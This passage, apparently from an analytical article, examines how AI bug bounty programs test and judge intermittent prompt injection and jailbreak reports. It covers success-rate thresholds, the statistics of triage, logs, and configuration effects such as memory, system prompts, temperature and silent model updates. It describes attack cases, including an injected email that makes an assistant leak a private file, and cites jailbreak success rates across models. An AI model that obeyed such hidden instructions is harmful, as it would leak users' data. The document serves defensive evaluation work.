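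A low threshold could also bring in many weak attacks. A researcher might separately submit 50 versions of an instruction, each of which works 1% of the time because of the same weakness. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because duplicates are hard to identify. Prompt injection reports could have the same problem if vendors accepted very low success rates, although none of them has given this as a reason for a threshold.

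Programs also consider whether a report can lead to a fix. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the program exists "to reward for bug fixes" and can't reward "requests for general product improvements". In an older copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI says it credits the first person to report a flaw that leads to "a code or configuration change". Google says that reproducibility is "key" to giving product teams details they can act on, and that its staff may try to generate logs of the problem before passing a report on.

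A fix is easier to check when the attack often works. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, ten failures in a row afterwards would be strong evidence of an improvement, because if the fix had done nothing, ten attempts would all fail only about once in 1,000 such tests. If the attack worked only 1% of the time, ten failures in a row would be very little evidence of an improvement.

This matters most if the vendor tries to fix the flaw by retraining the model. Engineers could instead fix the email attack by making the software ask for approval before it sends a file to a new address. They could test that fix by telling the software to send a file and checking that it asks first. The attack's success rate would make little difference to the test, because the model wouldn't need to follow the hidden instruction.

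### The case against 50%

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% requirement "far too high" and argues that vendors should accept much lower rates, or perhaps even a single success. Its main example is a terrorist group that wants a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and needs a jailbreak to work only once. The post also argues that vendors should pay for rare failures because they are useful to researchers.

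The example doesn't fit the rule very well, because OpenAI applies the 50% figure to prompt injection and handles dangerous jailbreaks in its biology bounties. But the argument still applies to prompt injection, because an attacker who can reach thousands of people doesn't need the attack to work half the time. An attack that succeeds 49% of the time is also almost as dangerous as one that succeeds 51% of the time.

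Accepting a single success would create other problems, because the result might be a mistake and the triager would have little chance of reproducing a rare success to check. A vendor could instead accept a low success rate if the researcher provides a large, complete set of attempts, including the failures and a control. The exception on OpenAI's program page is similar because it puts the burden of proof on the researcher, but the quoted passage doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

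This would move much of the work from the vendor to the researcher. At a 1% success rate, the researcher would need about 1,000 attempts to expect ten successes, with no guarantee of payment. Program rules may also make it hard to run that many attempts. Anthropic forbids researchers to disrupt its systems with "tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic", and 0DIN asks them to avoid harming a service's availability or stability. A slow script that makes 1,000 attempts over several days may be acceptable, but neither program says how many requests are safe.

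Outsiders can't check how many serious attacks the 50% rule has excluded, such as ones that work 30 or 40% of the time, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's program had rewarded six vulnerabilities when the post was written, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. The post suggests that the most likely reason for these low figures is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but says that low awareness or strict judging could also be responsible.

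## How triagers test a report, and how often the test is wrong

A triager who repeats an attack is taking a sample, just as the researcher did. The triager may see no successes from an attack that meets the program's threshold, or many from one that falls short. How often each mistake happens depends on how many attempts the triager makes and how many successes they require. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and 0DIN don't publish either number, and no other vendor seems to. Their actual error rates are therefore unknown, but a reader can calculate the error rates of any plausible test, provided the triager has the right configuration and the attempts are independent.

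### What a series of failures rules out

Suppose every attempt fails. An attack with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all five attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 45%. An attack with a higher success rate would work at least once in five attempts more than 95% of the time.

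| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 30 or more failures, 3/n gives nearly the same bound, where n is the number of failures. For ten or more, the bounds are slightly lower than the upper end of the Wilson interval, which also allows for error in the other direction.

Five failures are enough to close a report under OpenAI's 50% rule, but they don't show that the attack is harmless. The email attack, which leaks a file in 30% of attempts, would fail five times in a row 17% of the time. A triager needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer, once-in-a-hundred event that worried Google's staff.

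The researcher's own count can help the triager decide how many attempts to make. In an example from tianpan.co, a researcher claims 12 successes in 50 attempts, or 24%. If that is the true rate, 11 attempts give the triager a 95% chance of at least one success. But the true rate could easily be as low as 14%, and then the triager needs about 20 attempts for the same chance.

How much a series of failures should lower the triager's confidence in a report also depends on how often real attacks work. Suppose half of the reports that reach testing describe attacks that never work, and the other half describe attacks that work 30% of the time. After ten failures, the chance that the reported attack is real drops from 50% to about 3%. If real attacks work only 1% of the time, the chance drops only to 47%, so the triager has learned almost nothing.

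### Testing a 50% rule with ten attempts

A triager applying OpenAI's rule might make ten attempts and accept the report if at least five succeed. This test is often wrong when the true success rate is near 50%, even though it seems to match the rule exactly.

| True success rate | Meets the 50% rule? | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 3% |
| 30% | No | 15% |
| 40% | No | 37% |
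| 49% | No | 60% |
| 50% | Yes | 62% |
| 60% | Yes | 83% |
| 70% | Yes | 95% |
| 80% | Yes | 99% |

An attack that works exactly half the time fails the test 38% of the time, and each failure would lead triagers to wrongly close the report. An attack that works 60% of the time still fails 17% of the time. The email attack passes 15% of the time, although its 30% success rate is well below the threshold.

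More attempts make the test more accurate for most of these attacks. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, the test rejects an attack with a 60% success rate less than 2% of the time and almost never accepts a 30% attack. But it rejects a 50% attack 46% of the time, because the pass mark equals the expected number of successes. A smaller sample rejects a 50% attack slightly less often because it is more likely to hit the pass mark exactly, which counts as a pass.

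The triager can reduce false closures by lowering the pass mark, but will then accept more attacks that fall short of the threshold. The table shows this trade-off for ten attempts.

| Successes required | Rejects an attack at 50% | Rejects an attack at 60% | Accepts an attack at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 62% |
| 4 | 17% | 5% | 35% |
| 5 | 38% | 17% | 15% |
| 6 | 62% | 37% | 5% |
| 7 | 83% | 62% | 1% |

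A triager needs around 65 attempts to distinguish an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works 50% of the time, with no more than about a 5% chance of passing the first or failing the second. With fewer attempts, no pass mark keeps both errors that rare.

A false closure leaves a serious flaw in the product and denies the researcher a reward. If the triager accepts the email attack by mistake, the vendor pays a reward that its rules didn't require and spends time on a flaw that leaks private files three times in ten. Invented attacks never succeed, so they fail at every one of these pass marks as long as the grader is accurate. A vendor mainly worried about mistaken reports could therefore set a low pass mark, since a high one is mostly useful for turning away real but weak attacks.

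### When two people test the same report

Many reports go through two tests, one by the platform's triager and one by the vendor's engineers. Suppose each makes ten attempts and requires five successes. An attack that works 60% of the time passes each test 83% of the time but passes both only 70% of the time, so the chance of a false closure rises from 17% to 30%. If they pooled their results and required ten successes in 20 attempts, the chance would fall to 13%.

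Adding the results together also makes triagers less likely to wrongly accept a report because they retested it. If the triager instead runs ten new attempts whenever a researcher objects to a closure, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 28% chance of passing at least one of two tests and a 56% chance of passing at least one of five.

A triager who has the researcher's full records can instead check whether the new attempts contradict them. If the researcher reports 60 successes in 100 attempts and the triager gets 4 in 10, the report fails a strict test that requires at least five successes. But an attack that works 60% of the time gives four or fewer successes in about one in six such tests, so the triager's result is consistent with the records. Two or fewer successes would cast doubt on them, because that happens only about 1% of the time. This approach relies on the researcher's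 count, which the vendor may want to verify from its own logs.

0DIN runs each submitted prompt on all the models in its scope and rewards it if any of them scores at least 70%. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the score measures how much of the forbidden content an answer contains. It isn't a success rate, so one answer can pass even if the next nine are refusals. 0DIN doesn't say how many times it runs a prompt on each model.

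Testing an intermittent jailbreak on many models gives it more chances to succeed. If 15 models were in scope and the jailbreak worked 10% of the time on each, a single run on every model would produce at least one success 79% of the time. If it worked on only one of them, that chance would be 10%.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Making a fixed number of attempts wastes time when the answer is obvious early. If an attack works in its first four attempts, few triagers would want to make six more. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a triager stop early while still controlling the error rates.

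The triager chooses two success rates to tell apart. Suppose these are 10%, which the program would reject, and 50%, which it would accept, with at most roughly a 5% chance of error in each case. After every attempt, the triager updates a ratio that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far:

- The ratio starts at 1.
- A success multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, because a success is five times as likely at 50% as at 10%.
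- A failure multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.
- The triager accepts the report if the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95 / 0.05, and closes it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

If the first two attempts succeed, the ratio is 25 and the triager can accept the report. If the first six fail, the ratio is about 1/34 and the triager can close the report. Five failures at the start aren't quite enough, because the ratio is then 1/18.9.

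A triager doesn't have to do any arithmetic during the test, because a short table gives the stopping points.

| Successes so far | Accept if failures number | Close if failures reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot accept yet | 6 |
| 1 | Cannot accept yet | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 or fewer | 14 |
| 4 | 5 or fewer | 16 |

This test rejects about 3% of attacks that work 50% of the time and accepts about 3% of those that work 10% of the time. On average, it takes six or seven attempts when the true success rate is 50% and eight or nine when it is 10%. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 13 attempts and a pass mark of four successes to keep both error rates below 5%.

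The drawback of the sequential test is that attacks between the two rates can easily pass or fail. The email attack passes about 60% of the time and takes 12 attempts on average. The test doesn't apply a 50% threshold strictly, so it suits a vendor that is sure how to treat attacks at 10% and 50% but can accept either result in between. The triager also has to fix the two rates and the stopping points in advance, because stopping whenever they feel sure gives no guarantee about the error rates.

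*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's method to the related problem of checking whether an agent has got worse after a change to its model, instructions or tools. In experiments with five models and three kinds of task, the sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78%, although Bhardwaj elsewhere puts the saving at about 50%. The saving depends on how far apart the two rates are and how strict the fixed test is, so neither figure applies directly to bug bounties.

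Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict to pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to separate a real change from chance. A triager could use this verdict when time runs out. If the triager stopped the sequential test after 15 attempts, the test would still be undecided for about 6% of attacks that work half the time and 27% of attacks that work 30% of the time. Bugcrowd's "not reproducible at this time" comes closest to this verdict, but it doesn't distinguish an undecided test from strong evidence that the attack fails.

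### Looking at the original run

Triagers can often learn more from the record of the researcher's original attempt than from a few new attempts, but they need a way to find that record in the vendor's logs.

Microsoft asks people who report flaws in the consumer version of Copilot to type "/id" into the chat. Copilot returns a conversation ID, which the researcher copies into the steps to reproduce the flaw. For the workplace version, the rules of Microsoft's hacking event in early 2026 also required researchers to click the thumbs-down button under the response and enter "MSRC report" (for Microsoft Security Response Center) with the ID. This linked the report to feedback on the conversation. Microsoft doesn't explain what its staff can look up with an ID or how long the records remain available.

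Google's in-product feedback function also records the user's context and the model version, which a researcher writing from memory may leave out. But Kotsovinos and Flynn recommend it only for content problems, so it doesn't help with a prompt injection that steals a file.

For the email attack, a complete log would contain the email as the model read it, the tool call that searched for the file, the result, and the call that sent the file, including the outside address. These records are more useful than a screenshot because a model's reply can describe an action that never happened. Microsoft excludes cases in which a model only simulates running code supplied by a user. An email assistant might likewise write "I have forwarded the file" without sending anything. The log would show whether the software made the call and whether the call succeeded.

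A log also helps with the three explanations that Google's staff could not tell apart. Once they see in the log that the file left, they know the report isn't a mistake. If their own ten attempts then fail, either the attack rarely works or their configuration is different. They can compare the logs of the failed attempts with the original log to look for a different model version, a missing tool or a new filter.

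A log or screen recording of one success can't show how often the attack works. An old log also can't show whether the attack still works if the vendor has since changed the model or added a filter.

If the researcher submits the session identifiers for all 100 attempts, staff can recount the successes in the vendor's logs. They can also check the test accounts for sessions the researcher left out, which would expose someone who ran 500 attempts and reported the best 100. The logs are stronger evidence than ten new attempts, and checking them takes less work if a script can recognise a leak.

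### Replaying part of an attack

Engineers sometimes want to rerun an attack under conditions as close as possible to the original. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a study of how to test agents before release, says this requires controlling, replaying or at least logging everything random in a run. It also says current testing tools offer limited support for doing this.

With good enough logs, a triager could start a replay after the assistant has read the malicious email and give it the same search results it received the first time. This would save time and prevent a slow file search from spoiling attempts, but it would also change the success rate. If each of the attack's four steps succeeds 74% of the time, as in the earlier example, a replay that skips the first step works 41% of the time instead of 30%. The triager should therefore not compare the replay's success rate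 with a threshold for the whole attack.

According to Google, attacks that take several messages complicate testing further. If the model's second reply differs from the one the researcher got, the researcher's third message may no longer make sense. The triager can send it anyway, which may understate what a real attacker could do, or adapt it to the new reply, which makes the result depend on the triager's skill.

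Triagers can also run some tests on recorded runs, without making new attempts. Bhardwaj argues that this is true of four of the six kinds of test in *AgentAssay*. One checks each run against a written rule for the agent's behaviour. For the email assistant, the rule might be never to send a file to a new address without approval. A vendor could run that check on every log the researcher supplies, then start new attempts only if it still needs to know the success rate.

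Bhardwaj also objects that a pass-or-fail result throws away nearly all the information in a run. His alternative condenses the record of each run into a short list of numbers describing the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used. In his experiments, this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour where pass-or-fail results detected none. A triager could likewise notice that the assistant searched for the private file in eight of ten failed attempts but never sent it. That would be good evidence that the hidden instruction affects the assistant and a reason to keep testing, though it wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires an actual leak.

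### How much time triagers have

How many times a triager tries an attack also depends on how many other reports are waiting. Most of the available figures cover security reports in general, and vendors don't publish separate figures for attacks on language models.

Elastic, a search and security software company, describes its bounty program's workload in *Agents vs. agents*. The program received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Handling all 1,390 by hand would have taken about 27 to 53 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. Ten attempts on each report, at five minutes per attempt, would add 50 minutes and could double the work.

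Other companies report similar pressure. At Splunk, which makes data analysis software, it could take two or three hours to work through one report by hand, from arrival to a proposed verdict. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* says that Microsoft paid for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, with a sharp rise driven by AI in the second half. Microsoft presumably had to assess more than that, since triagers also spend time on reports that earn nothing.

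Elastic responded by automating much of the process. HackerOne's AI screens the reports first. A language model then analyses the ones that get through, and another reviews its conclusions. For reports marked for reproduction, the system sets up a temporary copy of Elastic's software and follows the researcher's steps. A person makes the final decision on every report. A typical report costs about $2 to process. The system's conclusions matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports.

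A system can agree with past decisions and still be wrong. If human triagers had wrongly closed a report of an intermittent attack, a system that closed it too would count as correct. Elastic also gives the system the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw and makes it ask for more evidence where that rate is low. This is sensible if the old decisions were sound. But if triagers had often given up too early on one type of flaw, the low acceptance rate would make the system ask for more evidence on the next report of that type.

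Research on public reports has the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues collected 8,542 valid reports and 1,400 invalid ones, but a report's status reflects what reviewers decided. To measure how often reports are wrongly closed, someone would have to retest a random sample of closed reports with many more attempts, before the vendor changed the product.

Elastic says that reproduction confirms about half of the findings it tests. The others often fail because the researcher used an old version, or turn out to be normal behaviour in the researcher's configuration. Its figures for how often it attempts reproduction are hard to reconcile. It says that about 70% of reports fail analysis and about 30% reach reproduction, but also that it ends up reproducing only about 40% of those that pass analysis, which would be 12% of all reports.

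For Elastic, reproduction gives "a concrete yes-or-no answer". That is reasonable for most flaws in ordinary software, but a vendor that copied the process for language models would have to add repeated attempts. Elastic shuts down each temporary machine after 30 minutes. At five minutes per attempt, that would allow six attempts, and if all six failed, the attack's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%.

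Automation could make longer tests affordable for some products. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run of an agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15, but his own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. The 299 attempts needed to look for an attack that works once in a hundred tries would cost about $9 at 3 cents each, or about $1,500 at $5 each. The higher total is six times the average reward of $250 reported for OpenAI's safety program.

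## Attacks that depend on settings, context or model version

The error rates calculated so far apply only if the triager tests an attack in the researcher's configuration. In a different configuration, more attempts will only give the triager a more precise estimate of the wrong success rate.

If a researcher reports 80 successes in 100 attempts and the triager gets none in 10, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the configurations differ or the researcher's count is wrong.

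*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test in its method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. The test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them must be noise. A triager who suspects that a setting matters could run two batches of attempts with the setting off and one with it on. If the batch with it on differs from the other two by much more than they differ from each other, the setting probably matters.

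### Who controls each condition

| Condition | Who usually controls it | How two people can get different results |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The developer of a product, or the vendor in its own chatbot | The researcher uses the default and the triager chooses 0. |
| System prompt | The developer | The researcher attacks a company's chatbot and the triager tests the model without its instructions. |
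| Memory and connected tools | The user, who may be the victim | The triager's new account has no saved memories or connected files. |
| Filters | The vendor, or another company that hosts the model | The vendor adds a filter after the researcher's test. |
| Routing between models | The vendor | The vendor's software sends the two requests to different models. |
| Staged rollout | The vendor | Only the researcher's account has the new version. |
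| Silent update | The vendor | The model changes but keeps its name. |

In a jailbreak, the attacker may control some of these conditions too. Someone who opens a developer account can write the system prompt and, on many models, choose the temperature. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually controls only the hidden text, not the victim's configuration.

System prompts can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, under 100 system prompts written by another model. They used the same set of more than 2,600 requests and changed only the system prompt. The share of successful attacks ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the system prompt. The absolute rates may be too high, because one of their two graders counted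 almost any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

Two triagers would almost certainly reach opposite verdicts on an attack with those two success rates if one tested it with the weakest system prompt and the other with the strongest. If each made ten attempts and required five successes, the first would accept the report 99% of the time and the second 5% of the time.

Some attacks are much less sensitive to such changes. *TRAP* (2025) describes an attack that steers an agent towards a particular option among several. Rewording the system prompt changed the success rate by no more than 4 percentage points on any of three models, and changing the temperature made almost no difference. A triager therefore can't assume that a different system prompt explains why an attack failed, but can test several prompts.

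Attackers can also vary the attack itself. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three styles of persuasion on Mistral 7B, another small open model. After three rounds of refinement, the styles succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of harmful requests, but 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one style. An attacker who can switch styles has a success rate closer to 88%, so a triager who tests only one style will underestimate the danger.

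### An attack that depends on memory

Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of attempts on accounts with memory on and 2% of attempts on accounts with memory off, and 20% of users have memory on. The average success rate across all users is:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.176, or 17.6%

The 80% figure is a conditional rate, the success rate among attempts that meet a stated condition. A program with a 50% threshold would reject the report if it used the average and accept it if it used the rate for accounts with memory on. OpenAI's announcement of its 50% rule doesn't specify which rate counts.

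The one user in five with memory on has an 80% risk and the others have a 2% risk, which averages to 17.6%. About 91% of the successful attacks hit people with memory on. The average helps estimate the total damage from an email sent to everyone. If assistants process 100,000 copies, the attacker can expect 17,600 successes. But if the attacker can pick out the 20,000 users with memory on, perhaps because the feature comes with a paid plan, they can expect 16,000 successes from only 20,000 emails.

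The average also changes when people change their settings, even if the flaw stays the same. The average would reach 50% once about 62% of users had memory on. If the vendor switched memory on by default, a report it rejected in March could qualify in April.

For these reasons the conditional rate is a better measure of whether the flaw is real and reliable. But researchers could abuse it by waiting until they have results and then defining the group as the accounts on which the attack worked, which would give a rate of 100%. Anyone should be able to check the condition before the attempt, and the researcher should confirm the rate on fresh accounts. The condition should also apply to a meaningful number of real users, as "memory on" does and "exactly 14 saved memories" probably doesn't.

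The researcher's records may show the condition even if the researcher hasn't noticed it. If the researcher makes five attempts on each of 20 accounts, and four of the accounts have memory on, we would expect 16 successes on those four and a total of one or two on the other 16 accounts. A triager who sees this pattern should ask what the four accounts have in common.

A new test account with memory off would be a poor place to check the report. Ten attempts there would all fail about 82% of the time, and the chance of at least five succeeding is less than one in a million. With memory on, at least five would succeed more than 99% of the time. Google has noted that a model's output depends on its context, and a new account has little of it. Vendors could keep a few test accounts with months of ordinary emails, files and saved memories.

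### Filters, routing and rollouts

The same model can behave differently depending on which company serves it. Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own developer interface doesn't have those filters. A researcher might find a jailbreak through OpenAI's interface that a triager can't reproduce on Azure, even though both tested GPT-5.

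Routing can produce the same disagreement within one service. Some vendors use software to choose which model or server handles each request, and none of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses that choice in its responses to developers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for another purpose. A change on 29 August increased the share. Some users then had problems while others saw normal performance, so Anthropic received contradictory reports.

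An unofficial copy of *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16% and that the routing was "sticky", so a user's later requests tended to go to the same server. The bug made answers worse but was not a security flaw. If an attack had worked only on the wrong servers, though, a triager starting a new session at the peak would have had an 84% chance of reaching a normal server, and repeated requests in that session would probably have gone there too. A researcher whose requests kept going to a wrong server might have seen the attack work every time.

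Staged rollouts, in which a vendor gives a new version to a few accounts first, have a similar effect. If 10% of accounts have the new version, ten attempts on one randomly chosen account have a 90% chance of testing only the old version. One attempt on each of ten randomly chosen accounts has a 65% chance of reaching the new version at least once. If the report gives the account and the time, the vendor can look up which version the researcher had, which is easier than testing many accounts.

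### Changes that vendors don't announce

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for users and is not publicly disclosed. The change might be to the model itself, its system prompt, a filter or the routing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that such changes can also affect companies that build products on a model, because the provider may change the model or its safety rules without changing the address that the companies' software calls.

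Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 developer services run by ten providers, and recorded the models' probabilities for the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the day before and flagged only unusually large jumps.

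They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 7% chance of changing during a 30-day wait for triage. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per service per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 services. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models, which several companies host. The method can't show what changed or whether an attack would have stopped working. It also covers only developer services, and chatbots may change more often.

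When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A researcher who asks a provider why an attack suddenly stopped working may not learn any more than they did.

Some changes to a system prompt are accidental or unauthorised. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If an attack had worked only under one of those prompts, a triager who tested it after xAI restored the original could not have reproduced it, although users had been exposed.

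### Newer versions aren't always more resistant

Vendors often prefer to test reports on the latest version, and if the attack fails there, they may seem to have fixed the problem. This is a reasonable guess in some model families. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, particularly within the same family.

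Other results show the opposite. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two kinds of automated jailbreak on three Claude models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. One tries many versions of a prompt and uses the refusals to guide its search, and the other rewords the request once to make it persuasive. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five grading models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

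| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. Part of the increase may be due to the attacking model, because Franco used a different one for Fable 5.1. The attacking models also wrote new prompts for each target, so the figures measure how well a technique works and don't predict whether a particular prompt will work.

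The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weaker on requests about ransomware and software exploits, which almost never worked on either Fable model. With Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. A triager who tested an Opus 4.8 ransomware jailbreak on Fable 5 would probably see it fail. That result would be accurate for Fable 5, but it would not be a reason to doubt the original report.

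*PandaGuard* (2025) likewise found that safety doesn't consistently improve over time, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be less safe than the older Qwen2.5. An attack that stops working on one version may therefore work again on the next, and Google's staff have seen this happen. Vendors that save old attacks can rerun them on each new version.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Developers can avoid some of these problems by pinning a snapshot, which means choosing a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the vendor can redirect to a newer snapshot. *Backward compatibility*, from OpenAI's developer reference, warns that the same prompt may work differently in two snapshots of GPT-4o and recommends pinning for more consistent behaviour.

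All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently used. One alias, deepseek-chat, moved through ten documented releases in 19 months. If a researcher reports only an alias, the triager may not know which model to test.

Chatbot users have even less information. Seven of the nine providers also ran chatbots, and none of the seven disclosed the exact snapshot its chatbot used. It is unfair to expect researchers to report a version that the vendor hides, so the vendor has to recover it from its logs.

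The vendor can also change parts of the configuration around a pinned model, for example by adding a filter. Abraham and Bucknall found no way for an outsider to verify that the weights (the numbers that make up the model), system prompt and filters match the version that the vendor tested. Replicate, a model host, comes closer to allowing this by identifying each deployment with a code calculated from its contents. A researcher who records the code can later show which version the attack worked on, and a triager can usually still run that version.

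Vendors eventually retire model snapshots, but they announce this well in advance. The minimum notice periods below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a copy of Microsoft's *Model retirements*.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants | Preview models may get only about 2 weeks, and safety concerns can shorten any period. |
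| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates. |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days for generally available models | Retirement happens region by region, with no published order. |

These periods are longer than most triage should take, so a triager can usually still test a report about a pinned model on the right snapshot. Reports about chatbots and aliases are most at risk, because the version behind them can change overnight.

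A company can also remove a model from its chatbot long before it retires the model for developers. Hong wrote in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Anthropic would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its chatbot's menu on 15 May 2026. Anthropic's current retirement date for developers is 30 November, more than six months later. Between those dates, a triager who checks only the chatbot might conclude that the model is gone, while other companies' products still use it.

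### If the attack needs an unusual temperature

Suppose a prompt injection works 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.8 but never at the settings that any product uses. It would harm no one, so the vendor could reasonably close the report and keep the details in case a product adopts that temperature.

The settings that products use don't matter for a jailbreak, because the attacker can open a developer account, set the temperature to 1.8 and get the forbidden answer directly. Huang and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 worked by trying many such settings. A program that covers jailbreaks through the developer interface should therefore accept the report, as long as the answers are coherent enough to be useful.

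It can also be hard to establish that no product uses a setting, because a researcher can't see how thousands of companies have set up their software. The vendor should do the checking, since it can see the settings at least for requests that pass through its own servers.

A vendor can keep outsiders from running attacks that need a non-default temperature by not letting them change the temperature through its official interface, as Anthropic has done on Claude 4.7 and later models.

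### If the attack needs one customer's system prompt

Suppose a shop builds a support assistant on a vendor's model, and an attack works 70% of the time under the shop's system prompt and almost never under other prompts. The vendor has a good argument for rejecting the report, because it didn't write the prompt and may not be able to change it. The prompt may even cause the flaw, for example by telling the assistant to follow any instructions it finds in customers' emails. The shop can fix that in minutes, whereas retraining the model could take weeks and cause other problems.

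The argument for accepting it is that other customers may have similar prompts. Companies often copy the vendor's examples or ask a model to write their instructions, so a weakness in one prompt may appear in hundreds. The shop also can't retrain the model, and a better prompt may only reduce the success rate. Even with Helm and colleagues' least vulnerable system prompt, 22.1% of attacks succeeded.

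A triager can get evidence on this by testing the attack under, say, 20 ordinary system prompts for similar products. If it works under eight of them, the weakness is at least partly in the model, and the vendor should accept the report. If it works only under the shop's prompt, the report should go to the shop. Many smaller companies have no channel for such reports, so the vendor may have to pass it on. In either case, averaging the success rate over all 20 prompts would be a mistake, for the same reason that averaging over users with and without memory would be.

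The shop should judge the report by the attack's success rate in its own product, where customers use one system prompt and the attack works 70% of the time.

### If the vendor has replaced the version

An attack may work on the day it is reported but fail when the triager tests it three weeks later, after an update. Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version, which could exclude this report if the requirement applies on the day of the test rather than the day of the report. The vendor can argue that there is nothing left to fix. It may also have updated the model because it already knew of the flaw, in which case the report is a duplicate.

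Researchers can't control how long triage takes. If a report qualifies only when the attack works on the day the vendor tests it, the same report could earn a reward from a vendor that tests it on Monday and nothing from one that waits until after Friday's update. Researchers would then have a reason to test the attack fewer times so they could submit sooner. The update may also have hidden the flaw without removing its cause.

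The fairest approach is to judge a report against the model version that was live when the researcher submitted it. The vendor can rerun the attack on a snapshot of that version or check its logs of the original attempts. If it has kept neither, it can't conclude that the attack never worked. Researchers seem unlikely to abuse this rule, because they would still have to find a real flaw in a live product before the vendor updates it.

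The case for accepting the report is stronger if the old version is still in use. OpenAI will serve the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to developers until 11 December 2026, six months after announcing its retirement. It may also let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. An attack on any of these models could still harm people who use products built on them.

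Vendors have reasons to limit this duty. They usually won't retrain a model they are about to retire, and they have already told customers to move to a newer one. Retirement may be the quickest fix if it is two weeks away, but if it is five months away, the vendor can add a filter or warn the customers who still use the model. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire a model early for safety reasons.

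Once no service offers a model, a report of an attack on it protects nobody directly. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could in principle still check such a report, but it would usually learn more by trying the attack on the model's replacements.

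## Using success rate to set severity instead of eligibility

A vendor can accept any attack that a researcher has shown to work and use its success rate to help set its severity, rather than requiring a minimum success rate. An attack that rarely works might get a lower rating and a smaller reward, but the vendor would still record it and decide whether to fix it. Security teams already handle some unreliable attacks on ordinary software this way.

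### A flaw that took 10,000 tries

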